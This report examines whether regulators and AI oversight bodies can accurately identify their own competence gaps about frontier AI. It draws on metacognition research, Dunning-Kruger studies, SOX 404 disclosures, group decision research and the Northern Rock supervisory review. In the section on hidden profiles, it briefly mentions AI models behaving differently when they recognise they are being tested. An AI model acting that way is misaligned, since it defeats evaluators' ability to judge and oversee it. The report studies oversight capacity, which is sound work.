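# Can oversight bodies tell what they do not understand about frontier AI?

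## What does it mean for an institution to know its own gaps?

An oversight body is a public institution that supervises, tests or audits others, such as a regulator, a supervisory authority, a government testing institute or an audit office. It usually reports on the firms and agencies it oversees. Some governments now also want it to report what it needs to understand about artificial intelligence (AI) but does not, so that ministers can plan staff, budgets and legal powers. This works only if the body can identify those gaps accurately, and even an honest body may be wrong about its own weaknesses.

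Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) uses much the same definition and adds that it has to change as the models improve. Lawmakers need a more fixed threshold, and several have based one on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. California's law SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and keeps its strictest rules for developers with revenue of $500 million or more, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The skills an oversight body needs change when the models do, so an accurate list of its gaps can go out of date within months, even if no one on its staff has left or forgotten anything.

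Different countries give AI oversight to different bodies. Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the country's AI Security Institute concentrates on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons or cyber-attacks. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Each member state must also designate a market surveillance authority to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found bodies that evaluate AI in eleven of the twenty places it covered. It records these bodies' mandates but does not establish whether they have the specialist staff, money or technical skill to carry them out.

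Governments can ask regulators to assess their own gaps. In her February 2024 *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, invited the communications regulator Ofcom to describe its current capability to address AI risks and compare it with the capability it thought it needed. She suggested including staff numbers, a budget figure and a plan for closing any gaps, and said the aim was greater transparency. EU member states must give the Commission a comparable account every two years, under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 70* page. Regulators can also use a workbook, *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*, to rate themselves as a whole organisation, by stage of the regulatory process, or by activity.

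The worry behind these requests is reasonable. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (August 2026), a letter to the UK's AI minister, warned that many regulators lack the specialist expertise to evaluate AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the AI Office's expertise in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

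In Donelan's comparison, however, the regulator estimates both what it can do and what it ought to be able to do. An error in either estimate produces a wrong list of gaps.

### Being competent and judging competence

A competence gap is something a body must be able to understand or do to meet its duties but cannot. The number of gaps a body has does not determine how accurately it can identify them. For example, a national authority with three technical staff may know exactly which tests it cannot run, while one with two hundred engineers may have far fewer gaps but a much worse idea of where they are.

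Psychologists use the word metacognition for a person's judgement of their own knowledge or performance. *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder* describes people who do well at a task without realising it and others who do badly without realising it. It adds that a person can perform poorly and still judge that performance accurately.

Experimenters measure how well subjects judge their own knowledge by asking them many questions with known answers and having them state their confidence in each answer. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, sort the results into a two-by-two table of right or wrong answers against high or low confidence, and use it to separate two properties that people often confuse. Sensitivity is how well a subject's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Bias is the subject's general tendency to be confident, whether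 the answers are right or wrong. A subject who marks every answer "low confidence" out of shyness may be mistaken for one who is incapable of self-judgement.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right, belongs with bias in this scheme. Someone who claims to be 80% sure of each of a hundred statements, and is right on eighty of them, is perfectly calibrated, but their stated confidence doesn't help anyone find the twenty errors. Similarly, a regulator could correctly believe that it has about half the skills it needs but be unable to identify which ones it lacks.

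Skill and self-judgement are separate but not wholly independent, because skill limits how accurate self-judgement can be. Fleming and Lau give the example of a subject who is purely guessing between two options. Half the answers are right by luck, and the subject cannot tell which ones by introspection. Their preferred measure accounts for this limit by comparing two scores. The first, d′ (d-prime), is a standard score for how well a subject tells the two options apart. The second, meta-d′, is the d′ that a subject with perfect self-judgement would need to produce the same confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is the subject's metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions was lost when the subject rated confidence.

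None of these scores applies directly to a regulator, which rates itself about once a year and seldom against known answers. The reasoning about guesswork does apply, but only up to a point, because people who cannot tell their good guesses from their bad ones may still know that they are all guesses. For example, an authority with no biologists can easily notice that it has none, even though it cannot judge a laboratory's claims about biological risk.

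### Gaps with and without a name

The missing biologists are a named gap, which is a missing skill that a body can describe without having it. An unnamed gap is a missing skill or concept that the body does not know it needs and therefore cannot list. The Royal Statistical Society notes in its letter that AI systems that perform well in testing can behave differently once in use. Suppose a regulator's staff treat a good test result as a settled fact about a product. Even if asked to be more candid, they would not report a shortage of people who can track how performance drifts after release, because they do not think there is anything to track.

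A body's rating or description of its own capability is a self-assessment, whether or not anyone checks it. An external assessment is a rating by people outside the body, who may well catch what insiders overlook. But if both groups believe that a good test result is conclusive, they will miss the same gap, which is then a shared blind spot. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

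Ground truth, meaning evidence of a regulator's actual capability that does not depend on anyone's rating, would settle a disagreement between raters or expose a false agreement. A crisis provides this evidence but also causes harm. A test with known answers provides it too. For instance, testers can plant a fault in a system and see whether the regulator finds it.

### Where a gap gets lost

A gap in an oversight body's understanding can persist because nobody there notices it, because somebody notices it but the body does not report it, or because the body reports it and nobody acts. Only the first is a failure of self-knowledge. All three end with the regulator failing to catch something it should have caught, so an outsider who sees only that failure cannot tell which was the cause.

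Workplace research has encountered the same ambiguity. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how employees respond to their leaders' negative emotions, distinguishes low voice from silence. An employee who offers few suggestions may have no others or may be withholding them, and a manager who only counts suggestions cannot tell which. Even when people do speak up, the problem may not be fixed. *Organizational inaction sustains destructive leadership in healthcare* argues that organisations may learn of a harmful leader and still fail to intervene. Spending money on a gap may not close it either. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish an organisation's capacity to oversee AI research from the oversight it achieves, since cost or negligence can leave capacity unused.

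Company accounts offer a rare chance to count how many weaknesses go unreported. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires firms and their auditors to attest in annual reports to the firm's internal controls, the procedures that keep its financial statements reliable. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied firms that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors that stemmed from weak controls. Every firm in the sample therefore had a weakness, which let them study whether firms reported weaknesses separately from whether they had them, as they explain in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2011). Only a minority of the firms had acknowledged the weakness at the time, and the share fell over the years.

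The American Accounting Association's press release *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives counts from later work by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu. Of 659 firms that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported a serious control weakness beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged one only when they restated. So 30% of the 448 firms that admitted a weakness did so early enough to warn anyone.

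The counts don't show how many of the 314 had known all along, and there are signs of both ignorance and reticence. Rice and Weber found early reporting more likely where auditors put in more effort, which suggests that reporting depended partly on detection. They found it less likely where a firm needed outside capital, which looks more like a motive for keeping quiet. Candour also carried risks. The later study found that firms that had given advance warning were 5 to 10% more likely to face class actions and 15 to 26% more likely to change top management. Its explanation is that early disclosure makes it hard for managers to plead ignorance afterwards.

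The 30% figure comes from companies addressing investors, and the sample leaves out firms whose errors never came to light, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for regulators. A regulator has no share price to protect, but it may still have a reason to understate its gaps, because the minister who reads its list of them usually has some say over its budget and reputation.

### A regulator that needs twenty competences

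Suppose a regulator needs 20 competences to do its job and lacks 10 of them. Its self-assessment lists 6 gaps, of which 5 are real. The sixth is a competence the regulator has but believes it lacks.

| | Regulator lacks it | Regulator has it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its list of gaps | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Not on its list | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The detection rate is the share of a body's real competence gaps that appear on its own list. Here it is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The list is fairly reliable, since five of its six entries are right, and a government that hired for all six would create only one unnecessary post. But the regulator also lacks 5 of the 14 competences it left off the list, so anyone who assumes it has all 14 will be wrong about 36% of them.

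A detection rate can mislead on its own, because a body can raise it simply by being more pessimistic about its own competence. A regulator that listed all 20 competences as gaps would score 100% but tell the government nothing about where to spend. One that picked 10 at random would, on average, find 5 real gaps and score the same 50% as the regulator in the table, but with five false entries instead of one. Fleming and Lau separate this bias from sensitivity.

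The calculation also assumes that somebody knows all 20 competences. Suppose the regulator's own framework contains only 16, because 4 of the 10 missing ones are unnamed gaps. The regulator then appears to lack only 6 competences, and because it has listed 5 of them, its detection rate appears to be 83% when the true rate is still 50%. An outside assessor who uses the same framework will also get 83%.

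The length of the list is an even poorer guide. It equals the number of real gaps multiplied by the detection rate, plus any false entries, so quite different regulators can have lists of the same length. Regulator A is the one above, and each of the others also has 20 required competences and one false entry.

| Regulator | Competences it lacks | Real gaps it lists | Detection rate | Length of list |
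|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50% | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 83% | 6 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10 |
| D | 18 | 9 | 50% | 10 |

A and B each list 6 gaps, though B is more competent and knows itself better. C and D each list 10. C is as competent as A but better at recognizing its gaps, while D is no better than A at recognizing its gaps and lacks nearly all the competence it needs. If A's list grew from 6 gaps to 10 next year, the minister could not tell from the number alone whether A had come to know itself better, like C, or was losing competence and becoming more like D. The minister would need other information, such as roughly how many gaps similar bodies usually have.

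Regulators in other fields already rely on such counts. English hospitals report safety incidents to a national database, and regulators use the rates to compare hospitals' safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* set out to test this practice. A high rate could come from unsafe care or from conscientious reporting. US securities regulators faced a similar ambiguity when companies reported fewer control weaknesses in the years after Sarbanes-Oxley. Either the controls had improved or companies had stopped reporting the weaknesses, and Weber thought his study with Rice and Wu went a fair way towards showing which explanation was right.

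## How well do people and groups judge their own competence?

Most of what psychologists know about self-assessment comes from studies in which people take a test and then guess how well they did. Researchers can check those guesses against the scores, but a regulator rarely has a comparable measure of its own competence. The best-known finding, the Dunning-Kruger effect, is that people who do badly at a task tend to think they did much better. Researchers have reproduced the pattern many times but have argued for more than twenty years about its cause, which anyone who wants to correct for it needs to know.

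### Four studies at Cornell

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, ran four studies with undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored each student by how closely the ratings matched those of professional comedians. In the second, 45 students answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a guide to the US law school admission test. In the third, 84 students answered 20 questions on English grammar, and in the fourth, 140 tried ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule. The students ranked themselves against their peers on a percentile scale, where 50 means average. In all but the joke study, they also estimated how many questions they had got right.

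Kruger and Dunning sorted the students in each study into quarters by score. These are the results for the bottom quarter.

| Test | Students in bottom quarter | Actual percentile | Percentile they gave their own ability | Questions right | Questions they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 16 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Law school logic | 11 | 12 | 68 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 17 | 10 | 67 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
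| Card puzzles | 37 | 13 | 55 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The weakest students thought they were a bit above average. The top quarter made a smaller error in the opposite direction. In grammar, they scored at the 89th percentile but guessed the 70th. They judged their own number of right answers almost exactly (they guessed 16.9 and got 16.4), so they must have overestimated how well everybody else had done.

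An accurate average can hide individual errors. On the law school questions, students guessed on average that they had 13.3 right answers and actually got 12.9. The averages were close because weak students guessed too high and strong students guessed too low. If a government surveyed twenty regulators and found their self-ratings accurate on average, the same errors could be cancelling out.

### The double burden

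Kruger and Dunning argue that unskilled people can't tell how badly they perform, because judging whether someone has done a task well takes the same skill as doing it. Grammar is the clearest case, since you need the same rules to write a correct sentence as to spot an incorrect one.

If this is right, unskilled people should also be poor judges of others. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters and had each one mark five other students' papers. The top quarter's marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom quarter's at 0.37. After seeing the five papers, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, which made those estimates more accurate, but the bottom students did not lower theirs, even though they had seen better work. This is discouraging for anyone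 who hopes that a weak regulator will discover its weaknesses by visiting a strong one.

The card puzzles tested this more directly. Half of the 140 students spent about ten minutes on a training packet on how to solve them, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then went back over their own answers and marked each one right or wrong. Among students who had scored in the bottom quarter, the trained group judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for the untrained group. The trained group's average estimate of how many puzzles they had solved fell from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained group's rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

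So the students recognised their incompetence once they had learned the skill. If the same holds for regulators, appeals for candour would achieve little, and a regulator would have to learn some of a missing skill before it could see how much it lacked. But the card puzzles all depend on one rule, and ten minutes of teaching gave the students nearly everything they needed to check their answers. Few skills in AI oversight are that simple. Even the trained students placed their test performance at the 32nd percentile, well above its actual rank.

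The double burden also has limits, as Kruger and Dunning point out. Most people know that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. To overrate yourself, you need to know enough to produce an answer that seems reasonable to you. An authority with no biologists can likewise tell that it lacks expertise in biology, but one whose staff can run a standard set of tests on a model and get a number knows enough that it could overrate its competence.

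### How noise can draw the same graph

Critics replied that the Dunning-Kruger graph would look much the same if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. People with the lowest scores have almost no room to guess too low, so their errors are mostly overestimates. If guesses are only loosely related to scores, the average guess in the bottom quarter will also be closer to the middle than the average score is. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

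People also tend to think they are better than average. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2022), Magnus and Peresetsky cite a survey in which 42% of engineers put their work in the top 5% among their peers, and another in which 94% of college professors rated themselves above average. In *Do opinion leaders know more* (2026), 2,022 Germans judged nine statements about agriculture, and 70% thought they had done better than at least half the population.

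A small simulation shows what these two tendencies do together. Imagine a large number of people whose true percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, and who guess their own percentile like this:

guess = 0.2 × true percentile + 0.8 × a random number between 40 and 100

The random number comes from the same range for everyone, so no one has more insight than anyone else. It averages 70 instead of an unbiased 50, which represents the better-than-average tendency. The resulting averages are as follows.

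| Quarter | True percentile | Guessed percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 58.5 | +46 |
| Second | 37.5 | 63.5 | +26 |
| Third | 62.5 | 68.5 | +6 |
| Top | 87.5 | 73.5 | −14 |

The simulated people have no double burden, yet with these weights, which were chosen to fit the joke study, the simulation matches its results almost exactly. In both, the average guess is 66 and the bottom quarter overestimates by 46 points. The correlation between guess and truth is 0.38 in the simulation and was 0.39 among the students.

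Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter was far worse. That is true of regression alone. If the random number runs from 20 to 80, so that nobody is biased upwards, the bottom quarter guesses 30 points too high and the top quarter 30 points too low. The better-than-average tendency shifts every guess up, which increases the error at the bottom and shrinks it at the top. Krueger and Mueller made this argument in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). (Joachim Krueger is a different person from Justin Kruger.)

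Others have since produced the graph from random data with little or no correlation. Magnus and Peresetsky describe a simulation by Ackerman and colleagues that used two random variables with a correlation of just 0.19. A critic writing in Scientific American describes getting the effect by giving 1,154 invented people random test scores and random self-rankings.

Magnus and Peresetsky went further and called the effect a statistical artefact. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow, halfway through a statistics exam, to predict their marks, and offered a bonus point for predictions within three marks. Because marks run from 0 to 100, weak students have little room to guess too low and brilliant students have little room to guess too high. A model built on these limits and random error reproduced the S-shaped curve.

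Their conclusion seems too strong. A model that assumes no differences in insight can fit the curve even if such differences exist. The best-fitting version also needed random errors of about 30 marks, but the gaps between the students' predictions and their results had a standard deviation of only 12 to 13 marks.

Across the study's four yearly cohorts, the average mark ranged from 33.3 to 43.0, while the average prediction stayed between 37.5 and 39.3. In 2017, when the exam was unusually hard or the students had studied unusually little, they predicted 38.5 and got 33.3, although they had already sat half the paper. Four cohorts is a small sample, but the students seem to have predicted a normal year's mark every year. A body that rates its competence against last year's AI models could easily make the same mistake.

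### Looking for what noise cannot explain

If only noise and optimism distorted people's estimates of their own ability, the line relating those estimates to actual ability should be straight, and the estimates should scatter around it equally at every level of ability. If weak performers also have less insight, the line should be flatter at the bottom, because their estimates respond less to their actual ability, and the scatter there may be wider.

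In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gignac and Zajenkowski had 929 people rate their own intelligence on a 25-point scale and then take an intelligence test. The relationship between self-rated and measured intelligence was linear, and the size of people's errors had almost no relation to their measured intelligence (a correlation of −0.05). On this evidence, less intelligent people were no worse than anyone else at judging their own intelligence.

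That result depends on how the researchers converted the ratings. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) notes that they turned the 25 boxes into IQ points in equal steps, so someone who ticked box 20 counted as claiming an IQ of 135, in the top 1% of the population. Hiller argues that this person more likely meant something like "better than about 80% of people", which is an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion exaggerates errors among able people and shrinks them among the less able, which could hide the difference the study was looking for. Hiller did not reanalyze the data and concedes that he is guessing at what people meant by their ticks. Gignac and Zajenkowski stood by their conclusion in a reply, *Still No Dunning-Kruger Effect*.

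The most careful attempt to separate the explanations is *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021). It starts from the observation that even a perfectly rational person would show some of the effect. Suppose you usually get about 12 questions out of 20 right and have only a rough idea of how today's test went. Your best guess is close to 12, which is too high if you did badly and too low if you did well.

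Their models give each person a probability, ε, of being wrong about whether a particular answer was correct. At ε = 0 people always know. At ε = 0.5 they might as well toss a coin. In one model ε is the same for everyone. In the other it falls as the score rises, which is the double burden in mathematical form:

ε = ε₀ − α × (score ÷ maximum score)

Here ε₀ is the error rate of someone who gets nothing right, and α is how much lower the rate is for someone with full marks. The models differ mainly at the extremes, so Jansen and colleagues needed many more people than Kruger and Dunning had. They recruited 3,515 for the grammar test and 3,543 for the logic test, using questions as close to the originals as they could get. They also stopped sorting people into quarters, because four averages are too coarse to tell the two models apart.

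The double-burden model fit the data better on both tests, by a margin that chance would very rarely produce. But the effect it estimates is smaller than its reputation suggests. Between the very bottom and a perfect score, ε fell from 0.45 to 0.35 in grammar and from 0.50 to 0.35 in logic. The weakest people could hardly tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but the strongest weren't very good at it either. Allowing ε to vary reduced the model's squared error by only 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. Low performers do seem to have less insight, but this accounts for a small part of the pattern in the graph.

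Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, reached a similar result with different data. They used a study of people born in Britain in one week of 1970, and compared 4,429 people's scores on 18 tests taken between the ages of 5 and 16 with how clever or good at school subjects they thought they were. Self-ratings tracked ability more closely among abler children, as the double burden predicts. Allowing for this curve in the relationship raised the share of variation explained from 25.0% to 27.6%. Women also rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than equally able men, a gap unrelated to insight, so self-ratings depend partly on who gives them.

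Dunning has also defended the Dunning-Kruger effect against the claim that it is an artefact, which McIntosh and Della Sala argued in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2022). In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), he says they object that the usual study uses one test score both to sort people by skill and to measure their error, so bad luck on the day counts as both incompetence and overconfidence. He replies that when Feld and colleagues sorted economics students by their earlier grades instead, the effect shrank somewhat but survived.

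He also points out that the misjudgement is real whatever causes it. A minister would be wrong to accept a weak regulator's inflated self-rating, whether it is too high because weak regulators are especially bad at seeing their own weaknesses or because self-ratings are noisy and people tend to overrate themselves. The cause does affect the remedy. More ratings would help if noise were the only problem, but more ratings from the same people won't help if they lack the skill to judge.

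### Professionals and general ability

The correlation between self-ratings and measured ability is probably more useful than the graph, though the graph gets most of the attention. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), Zell and Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses covering academic ability, medical skill, sport and more, and found an average correlation of 0.29. Adamecz and colleagues cite 0.33 from a meta-analysis on cognitive ability alone, and found 0.50 with their own, less noisy measures. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Assessed and Psychometric Intelligence* also found a moderate correlation, but with signs that the published studies inflate it.

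Suppose you guess which of two people is more able by always picking the one with the higher self-rating. With a correlation of 0.29, you would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. With a correlation of 0.50, you would be right 67% of the time. Both figures assume that self-ratings and measured ability follow a bell curve.

Zell and Krizan found that people's ratings of their own ability matched their performance more closely when they rated something specific, and when the task was familiar or simple. A regulator is therefore likely to judge whether its staff can reproduce a developer's safety test more accurately than whether it has adequate technical capability. But self-ratings may be less accurate for frontier AI, where little is familiar or simple.

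Trained professionals, like students, can misjudge their own competence. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (2006), a review by Davis, Mazmanian, Fordis and colleagues, covered 20 comparisons between doctors' self-assessments and outside measures. Thirteen found little relationship, none, or an inverse one. In several of the studies, self-assessment was least accurate among the least skilled doctors and among the most confident.

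Strict selection does not seem to remove the problem either. *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2024) looked at trainee surgeons removing gallbladders at a São Paulo hospital that admits only the best 5 to 10% of applicants. The quarter who operated worst rated their own performance about as highly as the quarter who operated best. The worst quarter overrated their work, and the other three quarters underrated theirs.

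Dunning gives an example of how often people detect their own failures. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment. Only three of the 36 (8%) realised at the time that they had failed. After watching a video of themselves, 17 (47%) recognised it, but more than half still did not.

### Thinking you can explain how something works

People are especially prone to overrate their understanding of how things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). After people wrote step-by-step explanations of how devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks work, they rated their understanding lower than they had before. They had mistaken familiarity with a device, and the ability to name its parts, for knowledge of how it worked. Ratings fell much more for explanations than for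 facts such as the capitals of countries, presumably because people can check at once whether they remember a capital.

In this experiment, unlike the others, nobody taught the participants anything or told them their score. Trying to explain was enough to reveal at least part of the gap in their understanding. A regulator could do the same by having staff write out, step by step, how they would decide whether a developer's safety claim was true. This would help less with unnamed gaps, because staff would not get stuck on a step they had left out.

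People find it harder to notice that their theory is wrong than that they lack one. Dunning gives the example of asking how much £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% annual compound interest. The answer is £265, but many people overlook compounding and say £200. They are confident because they are applying a rule consistently, whereas people with no rule in mind are more aware that they don't know. He reports that overconfidence is greatest where people hold a systematic misconception, which is also how an oversight body would develop a gap in its understanding that it has not identified.

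### Do groups do better?

Several people usually contribute to a regulator's self-assessment, which can make it more accurate. Suppose nine officials rate their body's competence on a scale from 0 to 100, each with a typical random error of 20 points. If the errors are independent, averaging the ratings cuts the typical error to about 7 points, which is 20 divided by the square root of 9. But if a shared flattering assumption also adds 16 points to every rating, averaging will not remove those 16 points.

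In the experiments reported in *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people who talked a decision over became more confident but were not right more often. Discussion can also improve accuracy. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen, Latham and colleagues had pairs of people look for a faint visual target and discuss it when they disagreed. Pairs outperformed their better member when both partners were about equally good at the task, but did worse than the better member would have done alone when one partner was much worse. The partners could tell each other how confident they were, but not how reliable that confidence was. A lone machine-learning specialist on a committee of generalists may well have the same difficulty.

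Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus had groups choose between candidates for student president. Each member knew some facts that everyone knew and some that nobody else did, and the best candidate looked best only if the members put all the facts together. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The groups mostly failed to find the best candidate because the members kept discussing the facts they all knew.

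Probability explains much of it. Suppose six people are in the meeting, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all six know stays out of the discussion only if all six fail to mention it, so its chance of coming up is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. This gap exists even if nobody is hiding anything. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

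Suppose a regulator's staff are drafting a list of its weaknesses. Everyone knows that salaries are too low and there are too few engineers, so both go on the list. Only one person knows that the testing team cannot tell when a model is behaving differently because it has recognised a test, so that weakness may never be listed. A hidden profile like this can cause an institution to detect fewer of its weaknesses than its staff collectively know about, even without the groupthink that reviewers found at the International Monetary Fund after 2008.

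There is less research on public officials. In *Bureaucratic expertise, overconfidence, and policy choice* (2017), Liu, Stoutenborough and Vedlitz linked expertise among bureaucrats to overconfidence, and overconfidence to a readiness to take risks in policy. This seems to conflict with the double burden, in which expertise should correct overconfidence. Both could be true, because an expert may judge individual answers better than a novice and still overestimate how far their expertise extends, particularly in a job that gives slow feedback or none. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and Jansen and colleagues mention them as a group with much better calibration than most.

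### Knowing about AI, and knowing with AI

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to rely on it too much than people who know nothing about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task and let them revise their answers after seeing advice. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to advice from an AI system. Those with some background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn describe the result as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. However, they measured reliance, and people can rely too much on a machine without thinking highly of their own competence.

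*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that an illusion of competence can also stop people from relying on AI systems when they should. It cites work by Chromik and colleagues that is closer to a regulator's situation. They found that people overestimated how well they understood methods for explaining an AI system's decisions, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. An official who has read a developer's explanation of its model could easily make the same mistake.

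AI tools further complicate self-assessment because users have to judge a joint performance. In the first study in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), 246 people answered 20 law school logic questions with the help of a chatbot. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population working without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which overestimation depends on skill, disappeared. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

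*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also examines how confidence can separate from performance, and argues that the Dunning-Kruger effect is a limited metaphor for this. It predicts that the gap will be widest where people get little independent feedback, as is the case in much regulatory work. Staff who use an AI model to summarise a developer's safety report will produce better summaries, but may think they understand the report better than they do. If they then rate their own expertise, the rating will partly reflect the model's ability.

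### What carries over to an institution

The percentages above can't be applied to regulators. The students in these experiments guessed their own scores minutes after a test, while a regulator's description of its own competence goes through several drafts, often by people who don't do the technical work. Nobody has ranked regulators by percentile, so we can't say that the weakest quarter overrate themselves by 46 points or any other figure.

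The reasoning behind the double burden carries over better, but it applies to one skill at a time, and an institution can have some people who lack a skill and others who have it. The strong students in the grammar study marked other people's papers quite well, and a regulator with one good evaluator of AI models has someone who can judge its other evaluators. The problem is worst for skills that nobody on the staff has. It is next worst for skills that only one junior employee has, for the reasons Stasser and Titus found.

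Unlike individuals, institutions can also keep records of past judgements, hire someone to disagree, or pay outsiders to test them. Experiments on students cannot settle how much these measures improve an institution's self-knowledge.

The students also had almost nothing to lose. Most got course credit whatever they guessed, and the Moscow students earned a bonus mark for guessing well. Their errors were therefore almost entirely errors of judgement. A regulator can make all the same errors, but it also has reasons to understate its gaps, and it may have a reason to exaggerate them if it is asking for money.

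## What did reviews after 2008 find that financial supervisors had missed about themselves?

Unlike most regulators, bank supervisors occasionally face a hard test of whether they can do their job. When a bank collapses, its supervisor usually has to explain why it did not step in sooner, and since 2008 several have published long and fairly frank explanations. These are about the best evidence available of an oversight body's competence, though they arrive late, after the collapse has done great damage.

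A supervisor misjudged itself only if it believed its staff and methods were good enough to catch a problem, and they weren't. A bank failure alone doesn't prove this, because the supervisor may have known that it couldn't watch every bank closely and accepted that some would fail. The useful cases are therefore those where documents or decisions from before the crisis show what the supervisor believed.

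### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that grew quickly by borrowing on financial markets instead of relying on savers' deposits. It ran into trouble when those markets became unstable in the summer of 2007. In September the Bank of England had to lend to it, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The government nationalised it early in 2008.

Northern Rock's supervisor was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated almost all of the UK's financial industry. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, eighteen months before the collapse an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock merited the lightest supervisory regime and extended the time between the bank's major risk reviews from two years to three. This was a judgement about the bank, but it also implied that the FSA would notice any important change between reviews.

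Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, asked its internal auditors in October 2007 to find out what had gone wrong. In March 2008 the Financial Services Authority published their four main findings:

- The supervisory team did not engage enough with the bank, and did not press its managers on how changing markets threatened its business model.
- Line managers did not adequately check the quality, intensity and rigour of the team's work.
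- Too few people directly supervised the bank.
- The FSA did not make sure that its supervisors used all the information it had about risks.

More money would have fixed the shortage of supervisors. The other failings were in how staff used the time and information they had, so a list of vacancies would not have shown them. For example, according to The CFO, the team supervising Northern Rock did not seem to understand the FSA's own term "close and continuous supervision", which meant regularly reassessing the bank's risks as new issues arose. If asked, the team could have honestly said it was supervising the bank closely and continuously.

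Most of the gaps in the bank's supervision persisted because nobody noticed them. Until June 2006 the bank came under a department that mainly supervised insurance groups, and then until February 2007 under a team whose only other firm was an insurance group. None of the three department heads responsible for it between January 2005 and August 2007 met its senior management in that time. The team met the FSA's requirements for informing the risk panel, but these didn't include any serious financial analysis, so the panel got none. The auditors thought such analysis might have exposed weaknesses in the bank's business model.

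One important exception came from the National Audit Office, which audits the UK government's spending. It found that in 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing financial institution. They did some work on these gaps but did not judge them a priority at the time. Three years later the Northern Rock crisis stretched the Treasury. The authorities had assessed themselves accurately and early enough to act, but they did not follow through. This was understandable because no British bank looked likely to fail in 2004, and ministers can't tell from a list of gaps how soon any of them will matter.

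The FSA's board added a caveat to the audit, saying that supervision that met the FSA's own standards would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Sants said it was impossible to judge whether it would have. The caveat suited the FSA, but it is correct, because a bank's collapse is only indirect evidence about its supervisor. The audit's findings are stronger evidence, because the auditors examined the supervisors' work and compared it with that of the teams supervising five other firms.

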